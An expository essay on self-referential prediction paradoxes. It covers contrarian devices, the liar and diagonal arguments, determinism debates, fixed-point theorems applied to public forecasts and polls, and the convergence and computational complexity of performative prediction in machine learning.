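# Randomization, limited precision and fixed points as answers to self-referential prediction paradoxes

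## How an announced prediction can make itself false

A self-referential prediction is a forecast that can affect the event it forecasts. Election polls, price forecasts and traffic reports all do this to some degree, though the effect is usually small enough to ignore. In the worst cases, every possible announcement turns out wrong, much as neither "true" nor "false" fits the sentence "this sentence is false". Philosophers call this extreme case the paradox of predictability. Economists encountered it as a problem with published forecasts, and logicians recognise the same diagonal argument that Alan Turing used to show that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt. The proposed solutions differ in what they give up. Some assume that people react to a forecast gradually. Others let the predictor answer at random, limit how precisely the subject can see the forecast,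 or replace the single number with a set of numbers.

The simplest case is a box with a red light and a green light, which Ismael (2019) uses to set up the problem in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*. Someone enters a prediction of which light the box will flash, and the box then flashes the other one. An ordinary one-line computer program can do the same job by reading a 0 or a 1 and printing the other digit.

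An ideal predictor that must enter its prediction into the box will fail every time, even if it has the wiring diagram, all the relevant physics and unlimited time to compute. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, adds a clock to this setup. The predictor must press a red or a blue button at 11:59, and a small circuit lights the bulb of the other color at noon. A bystander who watches the button knows at 11:59 which bulb will light. The predictor can work this out too, but it can't use the knowledge to make its prediction correct, because changing the button also changes the bulb.

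A contrarian is a person or machine that learns the prediction about itself and does the opposite. For example, a diner acts as a contrarian if a friend tells him he will order the paella and he picks something else to prove the friend wrong.

### Private and public predictions

An economic forecast can make itself false even if nobody wants it to fail. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a co-founder of game theory, argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, he reasoned that a forecast published with authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome and so invalidates the forecast. Morgenstern thought this set social forecasts apart from forecasts of natural events, such as eclipses, which happen regardless of what is forecast.

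The weak step is the last one. A forecast can change the outcome and still come true, because the change may run towards the forecast. If a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. Traffic reports work the other way, since news of an empty road fills the road. (Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a continuous reaction always leaves at least one public forecast that comes true.)

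Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no causal effect, from public ones, which can change what happens. Let p be the announced probability of an event, and let the reaction function f(p) be the probability of the event after the announcement. An announcement is correct if f(p) = p, and such a p is called a self-consistent prediction, or a fixed point of f. Private prediction is the special case in which f is constant. The event has some probability c whatever the predictor predicts, so c is the only correct prediction.

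Whether an announcement is self-fulfilling or self-defeating depends on how likely the event would have been without it. Let b be the event's probability if the predictor says nothing, and f(p) its probability if the predictor announces p. The announcement is self-fulfilling if f(p) = p but b ≠ p, and self-defeating if b = p but f(p) ≠ p. Suppose a road would jam with probability 0.1 if nobody reported on it, but a published figure of 0.1 attracts enough drivers to raise the probability to 0.6. That announcement is self-defeating, but a published figure of 0.4 might attract just enough drivers to make the probability 0.4, so one self-defeating announcement is not enough for a paradox. The paradox arises only if the reaction function f makes every announced probability wrong.

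### From yes and no to probabilities

For a plain yes-or-no prediction there are only four possible reactions.

| How the event reacts | Outcome after "no" | Outcome after "yes" | Correct announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never happens | no | no | "no" |
| It always happens | yes | yes | "yes" |
| It conforms to the prediction | no | yes | both |
| It inverts the prediction | yes | no | neither |

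Only the contrarian in the bottom row leaves the predictor with no correct prediction to announce. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write the general problem as the equation P = f(P) and hold that such equations mostly have no solution. But when the number of possible outcomes is finite, most reaction functions do have a solution, though one is not guaranteed. With n outcomes there are nⁿ reaction functions, of which (n − 1)ⁿ have no fixed point, and so no solution. That is a quarter of them for n = 2, and the share rises towards 1/e, about 37 percent, as n grows.

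One might think that the predictor simply has too few words. Yes and no force it into a false statement, whereas a forecaster who may give a probability can hedge. But hedging fails too. Replace the input slot on the box with a dial that shows the announced probability of green, anywhere from 0 to 1, and wire the box to flash green exactly when the dial stands below a set number t. This box is a threshold contrarian. With t = 0.5 its reaction function is

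f(p) = 1 if p < 0.5, and f(p) = 0 if p ≥ 0.5.

Green is certain if the announced probability p is below 0.5 and impossible if p is 0.5 or higher. Since f takes only the values 0 and 1, a fixed point would have to be 0 or 1. But f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0, so no p satisfies f(p) = p.

A predictor who can announce any probability may still be unable to get close to the true one. If the announced probability p is below the threshold t, the gap between them is 1 − p, which is more than 1 − t. If p is at or above t, the gap is p, which is at least t. Every announcement therefore misses by at least the smaller of t and 1 − t. When t = 0.5, the smallest possible error is 0.5, which results from announcing 0.5. When t = 0.01, announcing 0.01 makes the box flash red, and the error is only one percentage point.

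The prediction fails because the true probability jumps from 1 to 0 as the announced probability passes 0.5. It therefore never equals 0.5, the only value at which the two could have matched.

### The liar sentence and the diagonal argument

The sentence "This sentence is false" has the same structure, since it is true if and only if it is false. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, its truth value v would have to satisfy v = 1 − v. Rummens and Cuypers derive the same equation for the box, in the form P = not-P.

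Unlike the prediction, though, the liar sentence refutes itself by logic alone. As Ismael points out, the prediction and its defeat are two events with a time lag and a causal link between them. There is no contradiction in a box that receives a prediction and then turns on a light. Dzhafarov, in a review of *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, imagines a demon that tries to predict whether it will move in exactly one hour, and gets stuck because it can contravene any prediction it makes. When the hour is up, the demon will still have either moved or stayed put, whereas no such fact will settle whether the liar sentence is true.

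The same construction works with computer programs. Suppose a program P could take the text of any program and correctly report its output, 0 or 1. A program C could then run P on C's own text and output the other digit, which would make P's report wrong. This is the simplest form of the diagonal argument. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) write their version as M = 1 − O(M, 0.5), where O is a device that reports whether M's chance of outputting 1 exceeds one half. They avoid the contradiction by letting O answer at random.

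C has to contain a question about C, and it can do so without containing a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. C is built from a template with a gap. The template's instructions are to take the text in the gap, insert a copy of that text into its own gap, call the result s, ask P about s, and output the opposite of P's answer. C is this template with the template's own text in the gap. When C runs, it fills the template's gap with the template, so s is exactly the text of C. The logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows more generally that any program can be rewritten to use its own source code as data.

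What happens when P is given C depends on how P works. If P runs whatever program it receives, it runs C, which calls P, which runs C, and the loop never ends, so P never makes a prediction. Fallenstein and colleagues show the same problem in Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The player who wants a mismatch has an incentive to be a contrarian. If both players were deterministic programs and each could perfectly predict the other, no pair of choices would be stable. More computing power does not solve the problem. A machine with a halting oracle (an imaginary device that tells whether any ordinary program will stop) can predict ordinary programs, but in general it cannot predict a machine that uses the same kind of oracle.

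A predictor with a deadline cannot loop forever, and failing to answer in time counts as an error. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) proves that every deterministic predictor with a declared limit on its running time fails on some experiment. The proof builds an experiment that runs the predictor on the experiment's own description, then uses the first predicted bit to choose a control setting that makes the recorded bit come out opposite. The experiment belongs to quantum control, but the obstacle is self-reference, not quantum randomness.

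The limit holds even if predictors are not treated as computers. According to *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), for every device that infers facts about the world there is some function it does not infer, even if the universe has finitely many states or the device can do more than any Turing machine. The same work allows that a second device may infer the function the first one could not. Similarly, whoever has to type a prediction into the red and green box cannot get it right, but anyone else in the room can predict the box easily.

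### Several correct answers

"This sentence is true", which logicians call the truth-teller, has the opposite defect, because it can consistently be called either true or false. The corresponding case in prediction is a subject that always does what it is told it will do, which Rummens and Cuypers call a fatalist mechanism. Its equation is P = P, which every value of P satisfies.

Ismael compares the two cases using an oracle that displays its answers on a screen. If someone asks whether the answer about to appear is "no", the oracle cannot reply correctly, but if they ask whether it is "yes", the oracle cannot reply incorrectly.

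When the prediction is a probability, more than one value can be correct. If the box is rewired to flash green exactly when the dial reads 0.5 or higher, 0 and 1 are both self-consistent, and every number strictly between them is wrong. If the box instead flashes green with exactly the probability on its dial, every number from 0 to 1 is correct.

This doesn't make the predictor less accurate, but accuracy no longer determines what it will announce, so something else must. Ismael observes that an oracle in this position can choose the answer whose side effects it prefers. For example, if a credit-rating agency's verdict decides whether a shaky bank survives, the agency will be right whether it predicts collapse or survival. Depositors can't learn from its spotless record which verdict they should have hoped for.

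### The impossibility argument, premise by premise

The contrarian yields a short proof that a certain kind of predictor cannot exist. The proof uses five premises:

1. Accuracy: the predictor is always right.
2. Obligation: it must answer, at a fixed time before the event.
3. Disclosure: the subject learns the answer early enough to act on it.
4. Inversion: the subject can do the opposite of whatever it learns.
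5. Exactness: the question fixes one definite answer, and the subject reads that answer without any blur.

By obligation and exactness, the predictor gives a definite answer a, either 0 or 1. The outcome is 1 − a by disclosure and inversion, but it is a by accuracy. So a = 1 − a, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. If the predictor announces probabilities and the threshold reaction replaces plain inversion, the same steps lead to f(p) = p, which also has no solution.

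Drop any one premise and a consistent story becomes possible.

| Premise given up | What happens instead | Corresponding way out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The predictor is sometimes wrong, or has to be right only over the long run | Calibration, which compares forecasts with long-run frequencies |
| Obligation | The predictor stays silent, prints an error message or computes for ever | Refusal to answer |
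| Disclosure | The answer goes into a sealed envelope | Private prediction |
| Inversion | The subject reacts by degrees, or cannot react | Continuous reactions and fixed-point theorems |
| Exactness | The answer is random, or is a set, or reaches the subject only approximately | Random answers, limited precision, sets of probabilities |

Some proposals relax two premises at once. A forecaster who draws each forecast at random and requires only that the long-run frequencies be correct gives up exactness and weakens accuracy.

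A subject can defy a prediction that nobody has announced to it. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), Scriven describes a subject that has the same information and computing ability as the predictor, so it works out the prediction for itself and then violates it. David Lewis and Jane Richardson named such a subject "the avoider" in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). Keeping the prediction in a sealed envelope helps only if the subject cannot work out the prediction on its own.

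Rummens and Cuypers consider whether the outcome depends on who calculates faster, the predictor or the subject. If both need time for each step, the faster one may win, but for any given predictor somebody can build a faster subject. If both are infinitely fast, the calculation swings between the two answers and never settles. If only the predictor is infinitely fast, it can win by waiting until the subject has no time left to react, but an answer given that late hardly counts as a forecast. The obligation premise therefore fixes the time of the answer in advance, and speed stops mattering once the subject has the answer and a minute to react.

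### What the argument proves about determinism

Most philosophical writing on contrarians is about determinism. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the positions of all its parts, and so had no uncertainty about the future. If that intellect were inside the universe and had to announce to the box what the box would do, either the intellect or the box would have to fail.

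Karl Popper concluded in 1950 that even classical physics leaves the world undetermined, because a physical predictor cannot fully predict itself. One of his arguments uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In it, a computer must predict whether it will later be able to settle a question about the consistency of its own information, a kind of question Gödel had proved undecidable. Rummens and Cuypers find this argument unconvincing, because a better-designed predictor would respond to such a question by printing an error message, which anyone could predict.

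Scriven's contrarian is a stronger example because its choice is an ordinary physical event. According to Lewis and Richardson, Scriven argued that the contrarian's unpredictability didn't depend on any indeterminism in physics or any gap in the predictor's knowledge. He inferred that the available information must imply either a false prediction or none at all. Rummens and Cuypers show that this inference fails because it confuses what the information implies with what the predictor can announce.

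Their demonstration adds to the box the stipulation that the predictor prints 0 by default if it finds no solution. The subject then does 1. Everyone, including the predictor, can foresee this, and the entire course of events is fixed. The predictor still cannot print the correct answer, because if it printed 1, the subject would do 0.

Rummens and Cuypers explain the failure by counting equations. In a deterministic universe, the laws and the initial state already fix both the prediction P and the action A. An observer outside the universe who makes a prediction P* adds a new unknown and a new equation, P* = A, and can always solve it. A predictor inside the universe adds the equation P = A but no new unknown. Because P and A already have fixed values, this equation may not hold.

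A correct prediction can therefore exist even though nobody can disclose it to its subject. The argument leaves determinism intact but refutes the assumption that determinism guarantees a perfect predictor within the world, whatever that predictor has to do with its answers. A second predictor down the corridor, with no wire to the box, would avoid the problem, so the predictor need not stand outside the universe.

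P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans had reached much of this in 1970, including the self-referential equation and the remark that a programmer could easily build a contrarian computer. They were arguing against Donald MacKay, who held that a human choice stays "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it. MacKay's position needs a peculiar notion of truth, on which a prediction of someone's action is true only if it would stay true after that person had learned and believed it. On that notion, the contrarian shows that some predictions lack a truth value, though the prediction in the sealed envelope is still true in the ordinary sense.

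Recent replies disagree about how much remains to explain. Ismael argues that a predictor inside the world could never have the information Laplace imagined. In Newtonian physics, a list of past events fixes a later event only if the list is complete, since something not on it might interfere, and no observer inside the world can establish that it is complete. In relativity, the event will be affected by influences that no signal could yet have revealed to the predictor. Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that the puzzle can be explained without these claims about physics. Someone contradicts himself if he says that he correctly predicts you will have eggs tomorrow and that you will choose not to when you hear the prediction. This contradiction doesn't depend on determinism or an oracle. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*,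 accepts the logical point but still asks what stops the predictor from knowing enough, and explains it by treating natural laws as summaries of everything that ever happens, including the future.

Garrett and Joaquin seem to have the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether the box is predictable. Ismael may well be right about the limits on information, but a predictor free of those limits would do no better at the keyboard, as Ismael's own account of how a prediction interferes with what it predicts shows.

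Another dispute is about whether the failure is physical or logical. Victor Gijsbers, whose position Takács reports and defends, derives the paradox from Turing's proof about halting. If the subject can run the algorithm that produces the prediction, then any predictor that uses the algorithm fails, whether it is inside or outside the universe. Stefan Rummens replied in 2024 that a prediction is a physical event, such as a record in a computer's memory or a state of a brain, and that the formal result has no bearing on physical agents. The two positions are closer than they sound, since both involve a subject that learns the prediction, either by computing it, as Gijsbers's avoider does, or by being told, as in Rummens's account.

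Takács goes further and concludes that no physical agent can predict its own decision, because learning the prediction changes the state of its brain and may make the prediction obsolete. But a change in brain state need not change the decision. In an example from Rummens and Cuypers, a man who hears that he will help his neighbour mend the shed can still go and help. Unless the agent is a contrarian, the argument shows only that a self-prediction can fail, not that it must. Takács also defines scientific determinism as predictability from within, so refuting it does not refute the weaker claim that the past and the laws fix the future.

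It is doubtful that any of this supports the case for free will. Rummens and Cuypers grant that even a soulless machine can act contrary to a prediction it is given, so this kind of unpredictability cannot be sufficient for freedom. In *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (2024), Syrakos tries to disprove the claim that the paradox allows for free will in a deterministic world.

### Four tests for a way out

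The philosophers mainly asked whether a correct prediction exists. A forecaster who has to publish something needs to know more, and four tests distinguish the proposed remedies.

For the threshold contrarian with t = 0.5, any exact number announced publicly will be wrong. A remedy has to change either the reaction function or what counts as an answer.

The condition f(p) = p is the strictest standard of correctness for a forecast, because it requires each individual announcement to state the true probability. A forecaster might accept a weaker standard, for instance that the event happens on about 30 percent of the occasions with a forecast of 0.3, or that a published range contains the true probability. Proving that some forecast meets a weaker standard does not prove that any forecast can satisfy f(p) = p.

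More than one announcement may be self-consistent, as with the conforming box. The choice among them then affects what happens, but the predictor can't use accuracy to choose, because any of them would come true if announced.

A proof that a fixed point exists, meaning some p with f(p) = p, may give no method for computing it. A forecaster must also know f, which describes how people would react to forecasts that nobody has published yet. Each announcement reveals the reaction to only one value of p, and the public's reactions may change before the next one.

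## Continuous reactions and fixed-point theorems

A forecaster can correct a forecast for people's expected reaction, but people then react to the corrected forecast, which needs another correction, and so on. This regress led many to think that social scientists could never make correct public predictions. Two papers from 1954 showed that this does not follow: Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*, on forecasts of prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon, on forecasts of elections. They proved that if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, at least one public forecast will come true. Continuity means that the reaction function f has no jumps, so a tiny change in the announced probability makes only a tiny change in the probability of the event.

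### The proof for a single probability

Let g(p) = f(p) − p, which is how far the true probability lies above the announced one. If the forecaster announces 0, the true probability can't be lower, so g(0) ≥ 0. If the forecaster announces 1, it can't be higher, so g(1) ≤ 0. If f is continuous, g is too, so by the intermediate value theorem g(p) = 0 for some p in [0, 1]. At that point f(p) = p, so p is self-consistent.

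Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a drawing of a square, with the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. Any line drawn across the square from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal. The threshold contrarian's line avoids the diagonal because it runs along the top of the square until p reaches t, then jumps to the bottom.

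The theorem holds whatever people want, even if they all hope to embarrass the forecaster, as long as their reactions change gradually as the forecast changes. It doesn't imply that the regress of corrections ever ends. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani complained that the philosopher Roger Buck had misread them as saying that the forecaster catches up with the public after a run of failures. They had claimed that some figure would have come true if the forecaster had announced it in the first place.

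The cosmologist John Barrow objected to Simon's proof in a letter to a newspaper, arguing that a theorem about continuous functions cannot apply to voters because they make discrete choices. He is right that the theorem doesn't guarantee an exactly correct forecast of a vote count, but the error may be too small to matter. Suppose there are N voters, and raising the forecast by one vote changes the result by at most J votes. A forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of N can't be too low, so either some forecast is exact or there are two neighbouring forecasts, one too low and the next too high. The gap between forecast and result changes by at most J + 1 votes from one to the other, so the better of the two misses by at most (J + 1)/2. If J = 1, that is a single vote. If the whole electorate switches sides together, J = N and the forecast may miss by about half the electorate. The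 error therefore depends on the size of the jumps, which can be small even in a discrete system. Barrow's objection has even less force when the forecast is a probability of winning, which can vary continuously even though ballots are discrete.

### Brouwer, Banach and Kakutani

With more than two outcomes, a forecast is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. For three outcomes, the possible lists form a triangle, and the argument about crossing a diagonal no longer works. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used a more general theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer. He proved that every continuous function from a region to itself has a fixed point if the region is finite-dimensional, closed, bounded and convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

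Brouwer's theorem gives no way to find the fixed point. For example, a box with red, green and blue lights might give green the probability announced for red, blue the probability announced for green, and red the probability announced for blue. The only self-consistent forecast is one third for each color. A forecaster who starts with "certainly red" and keeps correcting will announce "certainly green", then "certainly blue", then "certainly red", without getting closer to the self-consistent forecast.

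Stefan Banach's theorem gives a method for finding the fixed point, but it requires a stronger assumption. Suppose there is a number L below 1 such that any two forecasts produce outcomes at most L times as far apart as the forecasts. Then there is exactly one fixed point, and repeated correction converges to it from any starting point. After k corrections the remaining error is at most Lᵏ times the original one, so with L = 0.5 ten corrections reduce it about a thousandfold. The three-light box narrowly fails the condition because it preserves distances, which makes L = 1.

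Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to reactions that a forecast doesn't fully determine. Let F(p) be the set of outcome probabilities that could follow the announcement p. If each F(p) is nonempty and convex, and limits of possible reactions are also possible, then some p belongs to its own set F(p). The theorem covers people who are indifferent at a threshold t. If a forecast of exactly t leaves them willing to do anything, F(t) is the whole interval from 0 to 1, which contains t. But p ∈ F(p) only means that the forecast could come true. Something still has to make the event happen with probability t, and a box wired to flash red whenever the forecast is t won't do that.

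| Theorem | What it assumes about the reaction | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate value theorem | Continuous, one probability | At least one self-consistent prediction |
| Brouwer | Continuous, any finite number of outcomes | At least one self-consistent prediction |
| Kakutani | A convex set of possible reactions to each forecast, closed under limits | At least one forecast that is among its own possible reactions |
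| Banach | Shrinks all distances by a factor L < 1 | Exactly one self-consistent prediction, which repeated correction finds |

A further theorem, by Knaster and Tarski, replaces continuity with monotonicity and is useful mainly for answers given as sets.

### A contrarian that misreads the forecast

Even a strict contrarian can have a continuous reaction function if it can't read the forecast exactly. Suppose the event happens exactly when the reader sees a number below t, but the reader sees p + e instead of p, where e is a random error. Each time, e is equally likely to take any value from −w to w. The event then happens when e is less than t − p, which has probability

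f(p) = (t − p + w)/(2w),

cut off at 0 and 1. Below t − w the event is certain, above t + w it is impossible, and in between f falls in a straight line. The jump has become a ramp, and the ramp crosses the diagonal.

To find the crossing, set p = (t − p + w)/(2w) and solve for p, which gives

p* = (t + w)/(1 + 2w).

With t = 0.7 and w = 0.1, p* = 0.8/1.2, or about 0.667. The forecaster announces 0.667, the reader sees a number below 0.7 two-thirds of the time, and so the event has the announced probability. With w = 0.01, p* = 0.71/1.02, or about 0.696. As w shrinks, p* approaches t. A self-consistent prediction exists for any positive amount of blur, but not at w = 0.

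The random error must be drawn anew for each reading. A reader who always reads 0.03 too high is a threshold contrarian with a threshold of t − 0.03, and still defeats every forecast. Variation in thresholds across a crowd can replace the random error. If a forecast concerns the share of people who will do something, and their thresholds are spread evenly between t − w and t + w, the share follows the same ramp even though each person reads the forecast perfectly and switches abruptly at their own threshold.

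Announcing 0.667 works if the forecaster already knows to announce it. Suppose instead that the forecaster starts at 0.66, observes the true probability over many occasions, announces that, and repeats. With w = 0.1 the announcements run

0.66, 0.70, 0.50, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

The first forecast was off by less than one percentage point. But the ramp has slope −1/(2w) = −5, so each correction overshoots and lands five times as far from the fixed point, on the other side. Once the forecasts leave the ramp, they alternate between 0 and 1 indefinitely. With w = 0.01 the slope is −50, so the alternation starts even sooner. Repeated correction converges here only if w is above 0.5, but then a reader could misread the forecast by more than 50 percentage points and would learn little from it.

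A forecaster can do better by moving only part of the way towards the observed probability at each correction. With w = 0.1, moving one sixth of the way cancels the overshoot exactly, and a forecaster who starts at 0 reaches 0.667 on the seventh correction. Any step smaller than a third of the way also converges eventually. With w = 0.01, the step must be below about 4 percent of the way. The step must be smaller when the reader reacts more sharply, so the forecaster needs some idea of how steep f is before choosing it.

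### Several self-consistent predictions

A reaction that runs in the direction of the forecast can leave several self-consistent predictions, as with the conforming box. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI announces the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is then

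f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The second term vanishes at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three are self-consistent.

Not all three fixed points are stable under repeated correction. Near a fixed point, each correction multiplies the remaining error by the slope of f there, so the error shrinks if the slope is between −1 and 1 and grows if it is outside that range.

| Example | Self-consistent prediction | Slope of f | Effect of repeated correction |
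|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 0.1 | 0.4 | Returns to 0.1 |
| Bank run | 0.6 | 1.225 | Drifts away |
| Bank run | 0.9 | 0.64 | Returns to 0.9 |
| Misread forecast, w = 0.1 | 0.667 | −5 | Overshoots, ends in swings |
| Misread forecast, w = 0.01 | 0.696 | −50 | Overshoots, ends in swings |

Near 0.6, the error grows by a little over a fifth each round, always in the same direction. A newspaper that starts at 0.59 and keeps updating will end up at 0.1, while one that starts at 0.61 will end up at 0.9, even though the bank's finances are the same in both cases. Stability therefore rules out 0.6, but the newspaper's starting point determines which of the other two fixed points it reaches.

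Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers this multiplicity, rather than existence, the main difficulty. A predictor rewarded for accuracy may not pick a self-consistent number, because a different one may score better.

### How people react to forecasts

Simon was thinking of two reactions to election polls, the bandwagon effect and the underdog effect. *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies* describes the bandwagon effect as people shifting towards the leading candidate or the most popular policy to conform to the majority. The underdog effect is a shift towards whoever is behind. On the graph of f, a bandwagon effect makes the line rise and an underdog effect makes it fall. A continuous line that falls everywhere crosses the diagonal exactly once, so a pure underdog effect produces one self-consistent forecast. A strong enough bandwagon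 effect can produce several.

Weak reactions to a forecast change the result only slightly. Suppose a candidate would win 52 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point above 50 in a published forecast adds 0.2 points of support. The self-consistent forecast is then 50 + 2/0.8 = 52.5 percent. If each point instead reduces support by 0.2 points, it is 50 + 2/1.2, or about 51.7 percent. The slopes are 0.2 and −0.2, so repeatedly correcting the forecast would converge almost at once.

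*How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* used a survey experiment to test how news of a party's rise or fall in the polls affects support for it. People who learned that a party was gaining became more likely to vote for it, whether the party was large or small. There was some evidence that news of losses reduced a party's support, and none for an underdog effect. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues find the published literature divided on how strong the bandwagon and underdog effects are. They trace the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concern for fairness, so both could occur in the same electorate.

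The experiment also raises a problem for the theorem, because its participants reacted to a change in the polls, while a reaction function f(p) depends only on the current figure. If a forecast of 40 percent helps a party that stood at 35 last week and hurts one that stood at 45, then f also depends on the previous forecast, and each correction changes the function the forecaster is trying to solve. A forecast could still be self-consistent once it had stopped changing, but the experiment did not measure reactions to a steady forecast.

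Forecasts can affect whether people vote as well as whom they vote for. If a clear favorite's supporters stay at home because the race looks settled, a high forecast lowers the favorite's chances, and f slopes downwards. In *Price as Focal Point*, a paper on prediction markets, Nechepurenko (2026) lists this kind of disengagement as one way a public probability could influence voters, but concludes from earlier research that such effects on the mass of voters are mixed and often overstated. Donors, politicians and journalists seem to respond much more strongly. After the televised debate of June 27, 2024, the odds on the betting site Polymarket that Joe Biden would withdraw from the presidential race rose from about 19 percent to about 50 percent by the following day. Nechepurenko claims only that members of Biden's party were watching the market as well as the debate, not that the market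 caused their panic.

This difference affects whether the reaction is continuous. The reactions of millions of voters with different thresholds add up to a smooth curve, as in the crowd above. But if one candidate would quit when the odds fell below some level, or one donor would stop paying, other people's reactions don't smooth out that jump. The theorem's continuity assumption is therefore more plausible for vote shares than for events that depend on a few people.

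Sensible behavior by individuals doesn't guarantee that a correct forecast exists either. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question using a model of a whole economy in which traders face uncertainty. A statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

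Some institutions build in the jump on purpose. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted probability of graduating falls below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite data from Wisconsin public schools in which the likelihood of graduating jumps at such a cutoff, with the students below it doing better. This is a mild version of the threshold contrarian, since a low forecast brings help that makes the forecast too low. The cutoff can leave the model without any self-consistent forecast for some students, even though nobody in the school is trying to prove the forecast wrong.

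### When retraining converges

Organizations already correct their predictive models repeatedly. They deploy a model, collect new data, and retrain it when its predictions get worse. If the model changed the data, the retrained model will change them again. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt worked out when this process converges, and called the general setting performative prediction.

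Let θ be the model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ(z; θ) its loss, or error, on a data point z. Retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₖ).

If retraining returns the same parameters, the model is performatively stable. Three numbers decide whether it gets there:

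- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the model affects the data. Moving the parameters by a distance d moves the data distribution by at most εd. (The distance between two distributions is the average distance one has to move probability to turn one into the other.)
- The strong convexity γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upward as the parameters change.
- The smoothness β limits how much a change in the data can change the gradient of the loss, meaning its slope with respect to the parameters.

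The theorem is that if ε < γ/β, exactly one stable model exists and retraining converges to it from any starting point. After k rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the original distance.

The proof compares two models whose parameters differ by d. Their data differ by at most εd, so the gradients of their losses differ by at most βεd. Since the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, a shift of that size in the gradient moves the minimum by at most βεd/γ. Retraining therefore multiplies distances by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, Banach's theorem implies that repeated retraining converges to a unique fixed point.

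For a model that announces a single number and minimizes half the squared error, γ and β both equal 1, and the best number is the average outcome. The condition becomes ε < 1, the slope rule from the bank-run example. In Farina and Perdomo's version of the threshold contrarian, where the event still happens after a forecast of exactly 0.5, retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever.

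According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, dropping any one of the three assumptions removes the guarantee of convergence. But different assumptions can replace them. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) slightly changed the condition on how the data respond and proved that retraining can converge even if the loss is not convex, as is typical for neural networks.

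A stable model is not necessarily a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data the model produces never contradict it, even if another model would have produced data easier to predict.

### The cost of finding a fixed point

If ε is too large for retraining to converge, a fixed point may still exist, and the forecaster can look for it another way. This is easy for a single probability and a continuous f. The forecaster announces 0.5 and checks whether the event is then more likely than that. If it is, there is a self-consistent prediction above 0.5, and otherwise there is one at or below it. Halving the interval ten times in this way locates one to within 0.001. Measuring f is slow, since on each occasion the forecaster learns only whether the event happened. Estimating f(p) with a standard error of one percentage point can take about 2,500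 occasions on which the forecaster announces the same p.

With many parameters, the forecaster can't simply go up or down, and the search becomes much harder. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once the ratio ρ = εβ/γ is slightly above 1. This holds even if the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly to the model. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. In a typical PPAD problem, the solver is given one end of a path through an exponentially large network, with a rule for taking each next step, and must find another end. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, is equally hard.

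Why should such a mild reaction be so hard to solve? Take any continuous function T whose fixed points are hard to find, and suppose the data respond to a model x by moving to

(1 − λ)x + λT(x),

where λ is a small positive number. Choose the loss so that the retrained model equals the data. The data then barely move away from x, so ρ is close to 1. But x is stable exactly if x = T(x), so whoever finds the stable model has also solved the hard problem. The disguise has a price, because an error of δ in the first equation corresponds to an error of δ/λ in the second. That is why the hardness depends on precision. A forecaster who accepts a rough answer is safe until ρ is clearly above 1, but one who wants great accuracy runs into trouble almost immediately.

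Anagnostides and colleagues also proved, without relying on any unproven assumption about PPAD, that an algorithm that learns about the population only by retraining on its data may need exponentially many rounds, no matter how it chooses the models to try. But they give a fast algorithm that still works when ρ is very slightly above 1.

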